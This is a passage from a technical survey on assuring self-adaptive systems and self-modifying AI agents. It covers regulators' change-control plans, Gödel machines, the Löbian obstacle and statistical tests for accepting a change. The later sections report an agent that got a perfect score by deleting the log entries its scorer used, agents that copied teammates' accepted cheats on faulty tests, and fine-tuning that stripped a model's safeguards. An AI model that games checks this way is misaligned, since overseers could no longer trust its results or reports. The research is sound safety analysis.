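The method works for any neural network and any pattern of errors, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the other 99. Nightfall can break this assumption. An adaptation can too, because a robot that drives faster may see different scenes from those in the 99 cases. The 90% is also an average, so if a fifth of all cases occur at night, the margin could cover 99% of cases by day and only 54% at night. Zheng and colleagues point to recent work on margins that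 vary with the system's state, which could reduce this problem.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give each error rate in a model a range and compute the worst-case safety over all the ranges. To find how likely the existing model is to cover a new environment, they collect data there and use Bayesian updating to calculate the probability that the true error rates there lie within those ranges.

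In the waypoint example, suppose the range for missed collision courses is 2% to 9% and the other figures are exact. Without the extra checks, the journey is safe with a probability of at least 90.6%. If the classifier misses 12 of 150 collision courses in a new warehouse, the probability that the true rate lies in that range is only about 60%. Extending the range to 15% raises that probability to over 99% but lowers the guaranteed safety to 84.9%. A wider range therefore makes the guarantee weaker but more likely to apply. Peper and colleagues report that their method reliably distinguished familiar from changed environments in two simulated case studies. The check is done before deployment in a new place, so it wouldn't detect later changes.

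### A second loop that updates the learner

Lifelong self-adaptation adds a second loop above the MAPE loop to monitor the learned component and update it when conditions change. The second loop also keeps what the component learned earlier, in case the old conditions return.

Fan and Lin's system has a second loop of this kind, although a simple one:

1. It regularly tests the classifier on the latest 1,000 cases.
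2. If accuracy is below 90%, or the robot violates its safety or time requirement, it trains a new classifier on a mixture of old data and recent mistakes.
3. It rejects the new classifier if its accuracy on test data is below 80%.
4. Otherwise, it measures the new error rates, enters them in the Markov chain and uses PRISM to find new controller settings.
5. The new classifier and the new settings take over together.

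The old classifier keeps working until step 5, so the robot doesn't have to stop during the repair. Switching the classifier and settings together matters because PRISM has analysed the new settings only with the new classifier's error rates.

Fan and Lin simulated about 150,000 steps of movement in two environments that differed from the training data, one stable and one that kept changing:

| Classifier | Accuracy, stable | Safety, stable | Accuracy, changing | Safety, changing |
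|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the second loop | 85.9% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 91.3% |
| Never updated | 68.6% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The outdated classifier was less safe than random guessing, probably because a robot that guesses stops more often. Journeys took about 20% longer when the robot guessed. With the second loop, the robot met the 90% safety requirement on average, but so narrowly that it may well have fallen short for a while after each change.

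The loop also needs enough recent data to measure the new error rates. If 8% of the latest 1,000 cases are collision courses, that is only 80 cases. If the system misses four of them, its estimated miss rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 12%. In the waypoint example, the probability of a safe journey is 94.6% at a miss rate of 5% but 87.7% at 12%, so the system can't yet determine whether it meets the requirement. The robot could stand still until it had more data, but it would then meet fewer of the situations it needs to learn from.

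## How regulators approve software that will change

Fan and Lin's simulated robot replaces its classifier without outside approval, but the maker of an aircraft, a medical device or a car usually needs approval from an authority, and that approval applies to the version the authority examined. Regulators have started to allow software to change after approval, mostly by approving some of the changes in advance.

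### Approval of an identified version

In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) describes certification as the judgement that a particular system, used in a particular setting, carries no unacceptable risk. Traditionally, the authority makes this judgement after the software, the surrounding system and all the evidence are final.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines software as part of them. Developers usually follow DO-178C, an industry guideline that demands more evidence the more harm a failure could do. They give each released version an identifier and keep its requirements, code, tests and results together under that identifier. A later change goes through three steps:

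1. The developers carry out a change impact analysis, which traces the requirements, code, tests and timing that the change could affect.
2. They renew the evidence for those parts and rerun other tests to check that the rest still works.
3. They give the result a new identifier. Depending on how much the change could affect safety, the authority approves it directly or under a simplified procedure.

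Even a small change can invalidate existing tests. At the strictest level of DO-178C, testers must show that each condition in a decision can alter the outcome by itself, which takes at least six tests for a decision with five conditions. If a developer adds a sixth, the minimum rises to seven, and testers must also revise the old tests because they don't set a value for the new condition.

A self-adaptive system can fit this rule if its controller and its set of configurations stay fixed. The underwater vehicle runs the same software whether it uses sensor 1 or sensors 2 and 3, so an authority could approve all 147 configurations as one version if the evidence covers them. Loading a new controller, as ActivFORMS allows, or retraining a learned policy would create a new version.

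Rushby considers standards like this very effective in fields that change slowly, but less suitable for systems very different from those the standard was written for. They are also used mainly to check that software meets its requirements, which doesn't help if the requirements are wrong. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps was issuing correct commands, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. The backup didn't take over because it was required to do so only when both main computers had failed.

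### Rushby's proposal for runtime certification

Rushby proposes moving part of certification to runtime. Developers would first write an assurance case whose steps take the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This closely resembles the earlier formula S, D ⊨ R, except that it lists the domain assumptions D separately as A₁ to Aₙ. Tools can therefore generate monitors for the assumptions that the system can check while it runs.

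The system would also monitor safety claims from the top of the argument. Rushby sees little benefit in monitoring the detailed requirements of individual components, because certified software nearly always meets them. On the A340, a monitor for "the fuel pumps activate at least once per hour" could have raised an alarm. This property can be monitored because it has a deadline, as in the earlier example of acknowledged requests.

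Some assumptions can't be monitored directly. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements after the unit that supplied its autopilot with motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed that at most one was faulty, but a system can't always check this because it can't always tell which of its sensors are faulty. For such cases, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves in tests and raising an alarm when its behaviour in service differs. Such an alarm may mean only that the tests didn't cover a harmless situation, so logging it is sometimes the best response.

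When software responds wrongly to an unexpected event, the result can be worse than if it had done nothing. In 1997, the display software of an American Airlines Airbus A300 treated a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as impossible and reset itself. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover control. In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?* (2008), Rushby argues that emergency software must work when it is needed without introducing new malfunctions.

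Rushby's proposal for "runtime certification" would still need people to approve the argument, the monitors and the responses before deployment. The monitors would add evidence about conditions that nobody could examine beforehand. Aviation already uses monitors to trigger verified fallbacks, but Rushby would also count their results towards certification.

### Predetermined change control plans

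US rules for medical devices have gone further in practice by letting makers get planned changes authorised in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally assessed a device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change generally requires a new submission. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a maker to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device instead. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new submission.

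The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan for an AI device into three parts, which the August 2025 edition keeps. The first part, a description of modifications, should list a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another brand of scanner. The device has to keep its intended use. The description also states how often changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals.

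The second part, the modification protocol, covers four things for each change:

1. Data management: how the maker will collect new data and keep test data out of training.
2. Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers the retraining.
3. Performance evaluation: the tests, statistics and pass marks. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and doesn't release it.
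4. Update procedures: how users will receive the new version and learn what is different, and how the maker will monitor it.

The third part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. Two changes that are harmless on their own could interact badly, for example if one makes a device more sensitive to faint shadows and the other lets it accept images from a scanner that produces more of them.

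A maker that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the changed device without one is generally illegal. Changing the plan itself normally requires a new submission too.

### An authorised device and its first update

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if any of this information is missing.

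The team, which includes manufacturer employees, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. None of these patients were in the training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

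The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 points or more. Version 2 passed because the lower ends of the intervals were far above −10 points. However, it identified only three more patients and raised only three fewer false alarms, so the results don't establish that version 2 is better.

The plan also required version 2 to meet the original targets of more than 30% and more than 80%. Without a fixed reference, small losses could add up. Five updates that each lost 3 points would lower the first figure from 41% to 26%, though each might pass a test that allowed a loss of up to 10 points from the previous version. The FDA therefore asks makers to compare a new version with both the original and the latest one.

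Repeated attempts can also weaken the test. A version that is exactly 10 points worse has a 5% chance of passing. If a maker tried ten such versions and the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. A sound protocol has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter to allow for them.

Fibresolve's update was a single change designed by people, and the new network was trained on the same group of patients as version 1. The update is a good example of how a plan works, but it doesn't test whether a plan can control a device that keeps learning from its own use.

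The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic changes and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for those changes. *AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI after its release, counts over 1,500 authorised AI devices as of June 2026 and notes that they are generally locked once on the market.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk AI system through a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

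Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act permits systems to continue learning after release, within limits the provider sets beforehand. Changes to such a system or its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Suppose a program ranks job applicants. Its provider documents a plan to retrain it every month on new applications while keeping its accuracy above 85% for every age group. A retrained version that scores 88% in each group falls within the plan. Using the program to choose employees for dismissal would change its purpose and require a new assessment.

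The outcome would be less clear if the provider had written only that the program "will improve through retraining". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the advance description needs. A vague plan could allow almost any change, while a very strict reading could make the exception useless.

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Another law firm gives the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

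| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Under EU medical device rules, an update may count as a significant change and require reassessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to those rules. The proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026).

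Machines such as industrial robots will follow a different route. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amending law moved machinery to the part of the AI Act for products regulated mainly through their own sector's rules.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

Aviation guidance on machine learning is more restrictive than the AI Act. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer can still collect data from flights, train a new model on the ground and submit it as a new version.

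UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU, Japan and others apply, is the main rule on software updates for cars. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its update process. It must then determine whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official approval of a model before sale. If so, the approval authority must extend or renew the approval before the update's release. Otherwise, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority. If an update fails during installation, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

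The regulation allows frequent changes, but only from one identified version to the next. A manufacturer can train a model on data from its whole fleet and send every car the same approved model. If 100,000 cars each kept learning from their own journeys, there would soon be 100,000 different models, and the regulation has no procedure for approving them.

### What a plan can cover

To use a change plan, a maker must be able to describe the type of change and its test beforehand, but doesn't have to predict the result. For example, a maker can specify the data, method and pass mark for retraining a neural network without knowing what weights the network will end up with. This matches the earlier distinction between anticipated and unanticipated change. A plan could cover retraining the filter that selects configurations for the underwater vehicle, but not a response to a fishing net that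 nobody had thought of.

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that have not yet been identified. Some makers may not have intended to change their devices, and most of the period came before the final guidance of December 2024.

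Freyer and colleagues, whose team includes an employee of the device maker Philips, consider the plans useful but too narrow. They argue that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate changes when they submit them, and that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. In the EU, the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a static model, which can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

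Plans may also be too permissive. The maker runs the tests and decides whether a new version passes, and the FDA doesn't intend to review the adequacy of changes that followed the plan. Outsiders can't always check the maker's work, because only 72% of the plans Dabek and colleagues studied had public information on all four elements they looked for. *AEGIS* notes that gradual decline isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events may not reveal that a device is slowly getting worse after an update.

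Even if approval were faster, collecting new test data would still take time. Fibresolve's 300 test cases come from records gathered between 2005 and 2018, and surgical tissue helped confirm the diagnosis in about 95% of them. A hospital that confirmed five new cases a week would need 60 weeks to replace them. If the device learned from every patient, it would have changed 300 times by then, and the maker would have had to test nearly all those versions on the old cases or on too few new ones.

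## Proof and testing before an AI system modifies itself

Change control plans keep people in charge of each update, but some AI systems now write, test and adopt changes to their own code without human approval. Such a system needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to adopt a change. The rule could require a proof that the change is beneficial, or only a measured improvement.

### The Gödel machine

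Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. Engineers load an initial program with two parts. One part works on the task, and the other searches for proofs.
2. They also supply axioms, statements that the proofs may take for granted. These describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility function that the machine should maximise.
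3. The search runs many small programs, each of which can propose a rewrite and build a proof line by line. They can add only axioms, valid deductions and direct observations of the machine's memory, so every line follows from what the machine already accepts.
4. After a new line, a checker can test whether it is the target theorem, which states that switching to the rewrite at a given time has higher utility than carrying on with the current program.
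5. If it is, and that time hasn't passed, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace even the proof search and the checker.

Carrying on includes searching for better rewrites. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 100 to 110, but searching a little longer would raise it to 115. The target theorem is then false, and the machine keeps searching.

This comparison is the basis of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent and the utility function can be written formally, any rewrite the machine makes is better than waiting for the current search to produce another. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, but it need not be the best program possible. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved in a given system, so the machine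 has to ignore rewrites that it can't prove are improvements.

Consistent axioms can also be false. If the underwater vehicle's axioms stated that its actual speed always equals the ordered speed, the machine could validly prove that a rewrite is beneficial, even though the rewrite would fail as soon as a net slowed the vehicle.

Finding a proof may also take too long. Schmidhuber's initial search is as fast as possible only up to a constant factor, which depends on the length of the program that generates the proof. With ten possible instructions and a program of 20 instructions, the factor is about 10²⁰. If that program would take a microsecond on its own, the search could take about 3 million years. Some proofs are much easier to find. To justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, for example, the machine may only need to prove that the time saved outweighs the time spent on the change.

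### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a further problem in 2013, which remains even if proofs cost nothing. It arises when a program wants to hand over to a successor that reasons in the same proof system, T. The problem follows from Löb's theorem: for any statement φ, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ. (T must be consistent and include basic arithmetic.) The argument runs as follows:

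1. The current program takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. Creating a successor is also an action.
2. The successor will follow the same rule, but in situations that the current program can't foresee, so the current program can't check each of its actions beforehand.
3. The current program can prove that the successor will act only when T proves the action safe.
4. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it also needs the general principle that whatever T proves safe is safe.
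5. By Löb's theorem, T can't supply that principle, except for actions it can already prove safe one by one.

The current program can't use T to prove that T is reliable or that the successor is harmless, even if both are true. A Gödel machine has the same difficulty if the rewritten program would make further rewrites based on its own proofs.

One way around the obstacle is to give the current program a stronger system, T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. The program can then approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can't approve another that uses T. Stacking ten such axioms would allow ten generations, each with a weaker system than the one before.

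People can instead vouch for T themselves and prevent the program from modifying the checker. The program then never has to prove that T is reliable, but it also can't improve the checker. A third option is to allow only successors that provably behave exactly like the current program, though they may run faster. This rules out any successor that makes better decisions.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this by sketching conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties in their successors. The drawback is that such an agent only expects its successor to do well, and that expectation depends on its probabilities being sensible.

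### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that measures the result of each change instead of proving beforehand that it will help. They considered such proof impossible in practice for most changes. For example, giving a coding agent a new testing tool might improve its work or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

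The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version first attempts ten programming tasks, and promising versions attempt up to 200. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, as two of the best agent's ancestors did.

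After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agents compared with the starting agent as follows:

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, the benchmark used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the benchmark used for selection | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, after selection on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after selection on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

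Luck in selection can't explain the gain on SWE-bench. If all 80 new versions had been no better than the starting agent, and each had attempted 200 tasks independently, the highest score would have been about 27%. The Polyglot result for the agent selected on SWE-bench is even stronger evidence, because Polyglot wasn't used to choose that agent. The last gain is much less certain, since chance could produce a difference of 4.5 points on 200 tasks.

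Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated sandbox with time limits. They monitored the changes and recorded which version came from which. The agents could edit only their own code, not the procedure that managed the archive and chose parents. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour.

In a separate experiment, researchers rewarded agents for fixing a fault in which the language model reported using tools it hadn't used. After only two modifications, one agent got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by removing the log entries that the scoring program relied on. Another agent did reduce the fault but scored 1.67 out of 2, so a rule that kept the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the wrong one. Such cases were more frequent when agents could read the scoring code, which they couldn't in this experiment.

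Later systems change how the search works. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) also improves coding agents that edit their own code. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), its method evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task, so nobody can examine the final version before it is in use. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the archive but also lets agents edit the procedure that generates their modifications, which removes one of the fixed parts that made the original system easier to supervise.

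### Why a reused test becomes weaker evidence

A test score is good evidence about a version of a system if the test played no part in producing or selecting that version. A self-improvement loop uses test scores to choose which version to keep and what to try next. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways this leads to false improvements.

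Choosing the candidate with the highest test score favours lucky ones. If eight equally good agents each solve half of all tasks on average, the highest of their scores on 200 independent tasks will be about 55%. Repeated testing also gives useless changes more chances to pass, as when a medical device maker tests ten versions of a device. Correcting for the number of tests can address both problems.

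Reusing the same tasks creates a further problem, which these corrections don't cover. Once a system has learned which tasks it failed, it can write changes that help only on those tasks. The next version then depends partly on the test, which violates the standard statistical assumption that the two are independent. Fresh tasks would solve this, but a long run needs a great many of them.

### Statistical rules for accepting a change

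Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test. The system may propose changes however it likes, but it must freeze each candidate and compare it with the current version on newly drawn tasks. To limit errors over the whole run, the rule gives each test a share of a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, test number k may have an error probability of at most

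0.05 / (k(k + 1))

The allowed chance of accepting a change that isn't an improvement is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs, so it has at least a 95% chance of never accepting such a change.

In one set of simulations, Wu and colleagues let a program choose settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. A simple rule, which accepted any candidate with a better result on eight tasks, wrongly accepted at least one candidate in 76.5% of runs.

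Stricter rules for accepting a change require more data. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one simple type of test, about 9,500 tasks are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of accepting a true improvement of 5 percentage points. The tenth test requires about 14,700. More efficient types of test require fewer tasks, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200.

The method of Sun and colleagues can reuse one set of tasks because it tells the system only whether a candidate passed, not its score or which tasks it failed. Even these decisions reveal something about the test, so the method accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. With eight candidates per round and an error budget of again 5%, a first-round candidate that differs from the current version on 20 tasks has to win 18 of them. By round 50, after five accepted changes, there are about 62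 billion possible sequences of decisions, and a candidate would need at least 61 wins even if it lost none.

Sun and colleagues tested this method on programs that classify forest types, with 200 rounds per run and 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. None of the changes it accepted were false acceptances, compared with up to 20.7% under other methods. Its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives, so the other methods' false acceptances had done little lasting damage to their scores.

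Other results on final scores conflict. *TAME* (2026) reports that Hu and Tang found no advantage over keeping whichever version scores better, whereas another method, SAGE, beat that simple rule in all 20 of its settings. The case for a strict rule is stronger when one bad change can do harm that later improvements don't undo.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a looser standard than ruling out any error in a whole run, which can block useful changes. The standard limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. At a limit of 5%, up to two of 40 accepted changes could be expected to cause such a loss. That may be tolerable for a program that sorts photographs, but not for one that controls an aircraft.

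All these guarantees apply to the measured quantity, which is usually an average. Suppose 90% of the tasks test coding and 10% test whether the agent stays within its permissions. A change that raises the coding score by 5 points and lowers the permissions score by 20 raises the average by 2.5 points, so a perfect statistical test would accept it. Engineers can set a separate limit for each group of tasks, but they have to know which groups matter.

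An accepted change may also alter the tasks the system faces later. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a correction for this, but doesn't prove that its combination of methods is safe. Wu and colleagues assume a fixed set of conditions and a protected layer that the system can't modify, which contains the test data, the scoring program and the record of the error budget. Changing that layer requires a separate justification. The layer resembles the fixed checker that avoids the Löbian obstacle, and has the same drawback.

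### Cheaper proofs and the choice of property

Proof takes much less effort now than when Zhang and colleagues gave up on it. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) presented a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an algebra result whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by people, wrote some 43.1 million lines for the proof checker Lean in 24 days. A month earlier, Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reported that the AI model Claude had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

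Lean checks every step, so readers can trust such a result without reading 43 million lines. They can concentrate on whether the final statement and its definitions express what mathematicians meant. The checking can also expose mistakes that people missed. Axiom found and had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

For software with a precise specification, this could make a large difference. Engineers could prove that a sandbox blocks every forbidden operation, or that the record of an error budget never resets. They could also prove the correctness of the virtual machine that runs ActivFORMS controllers, for which Iftikhar and Weyns relied on ten tests. An AI system could rewrite the underwater vehicle's controller as long as each version came with a proof of R4, that the controller chooses zero speed when time runs out.

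The Löbian obstacle limits what a system can prove however much computation it uses, so making proofs easier to produce doesn't remove it. Someone also has to specify what to prove. Mathematicians had settled what the classification should say decades before the agents started work, but nobody has a comparable statement for "this version is a better assistant", or axioms that describe how users will behave.

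Gopinath argues that people and institutions must still choose the limits of acceptable behaviour, and that showing that the real system matches the formal model is a separate task. Gopinath would also require a system to preserve its unfinished obligations when it changes version. If an agent has promised to delete a customer's data by Friday, its successor must still do so, even if the successor is correct in every respect when considered alone.

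A score is precise enough to prove things about, but such a proof can be correct even when the agent has a fault. The agent that removed its log entries did achieve a perfect score under the scoring program's rules, and proving this would not have ruled out the fault.

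## Whether the methods carry over to AI models that keep changing

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work with other agents. Developers retrain the model, add tools and edit its instructions, and some agents also edit their own code. The methods that engineers built for self-adaptive systems could help to assure such an agent, but only as far as it meets the conditions behind their guarantees. The underwater vehicle meets seven:

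| Condition | How the underwater vehicle meets it |
|---|---|
| Requirements are measurable | A program can count accurate measurements |
| Engineers can describe every configuration | Each one is a set of active sensors and a speed |
| The controller stays fixed | The same MAPE automata run throughout the mission |
| The system doesn't influence its monitors | A sensor works at the same rate whether or not anyone counts |
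| Evidence arrives before action | The controller checks a configuration before switching to it |
| Evidence about the parts composes | The sensors' measurements add up |
| A usable fallback exists | The vehicle can stop |

### Requirements without an agreed right answer

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it reported its actions to users (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

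Part of that requirement is easy to measure. "The agent never writes to a file outside the project folder" is a safety property, so a monitor can check it and an enforcer can block any write that would violate it. Scope is harder to judge. If a user asks an agent to repair a failing test and the agent also upgrades a library that the test uses, reviewers might disagree about whether the upgrade was necessary or unauthorised.

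Lee and colleagues point out that evaluators of AI systems often have no stable ground truth, so they compare a system with the people or software already doing the job. If two experts agree on 80% of the bids they assess for government contracts, and an AI system agrees with each of them on 80% too, the system looks no worse than the existing process. But nobody formally certified that process, and the system and both experts could share the same bias.

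### Configurations that include what the agent has read

Engineers can identify a version of a model exactly by storing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For the vehicle, the description that identifies a configuration is also enough to predict its performance, because the sensors and speed are inputs to the Markov chain. Nobody can predict a large model's behaviour from its weights in this way. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand.

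The weights also do not include the text that the agent reads while it works. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Of the agents that were shown no work from teammates, 4 of 68 cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

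The weights were identical in both groups, so a record of the weights alone would show them as one configuration. Developers can store the instructions too, but an agent that searches the web or reads other agents' messages takes in text the developers have never seen.

### Agents that seldom cheat alone

Vaid also tested whether evidence about one agent holds for a team. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating code labeled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

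Engineers who had measured the 7% and assumed that agents behave independently would expect about one cheat from a team of 16. But the probability that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the system accepts that cheat and the other 15 agents see it, about 14 of them would follow at the 94% rate. Assume-guarantee reasoning could record the missing condition, that the agent hasn't seen an accepted cheat, but a teammate's accepted cheat would break that condition once the other agents saw it.

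Catching cheats didn't stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected cheat still shows them how. A correct alarm from a runtime monitor may therefore do little good unless the system also hides the offending work from other agents.

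Cheating was less common when a fresh agent took over or an honest teammate gave a warning. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so restarting agents between tasks may remove most of the effect. In a separate test with one cheater per team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest teammate, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings reduced cheating much less once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

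Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the 94% is not an estimate for agents in ordinary use. The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Engineers can still test for composition, but they have to test whole teams whose agents can see one another's graded work.

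### What further training does to tested behaviour

The vehicle's controller decides on changes, and its sensors carry out the task. In an agent, the same language model often does both, writing the code and choosing which tool to use next. Developers can restore this separation by putting the model inside a fixed program that controls its permissions and versions. A proof about that program remains valid when the model changes, just as a Simplex proof remains valid when engineers replace the high-performance controller. The proof doesn't cover what the model does within its permissions.

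Continual learning trains a model on new data, which adjusts weights that its earlier behaviour also depends on. The model can therefore lose abilities it had when engineers tested it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found this in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The larger models in that range forgot more, possibly because they started with more ability to lose. Current leading models are far larger, and the trend may not extend to them.

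A model can also keep its abilities while its behavior changes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples removed its safeguards and cost less than $0.20. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. A test result showing that a model refuses dangerous requests may therefore no longer hold after an update unrelated to safety.

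Developers often reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data, or by penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Neither method limits how much the model can forget. Another approach, *LoRA* (2021), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000. Developers can undo an update and restore the old model exactly by removing the addition, but while the addition is in place, nothing limits how much the model's behaviour can change.

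Certified updates provide a bound on how badly a model can perform after further training. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) confine each weight to an interval and calculate the worst result that any combination of weights in those intervals could give. Later training may move the weights only within the intervals.

Suppose a very simple filter blocks a request if

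w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ 1

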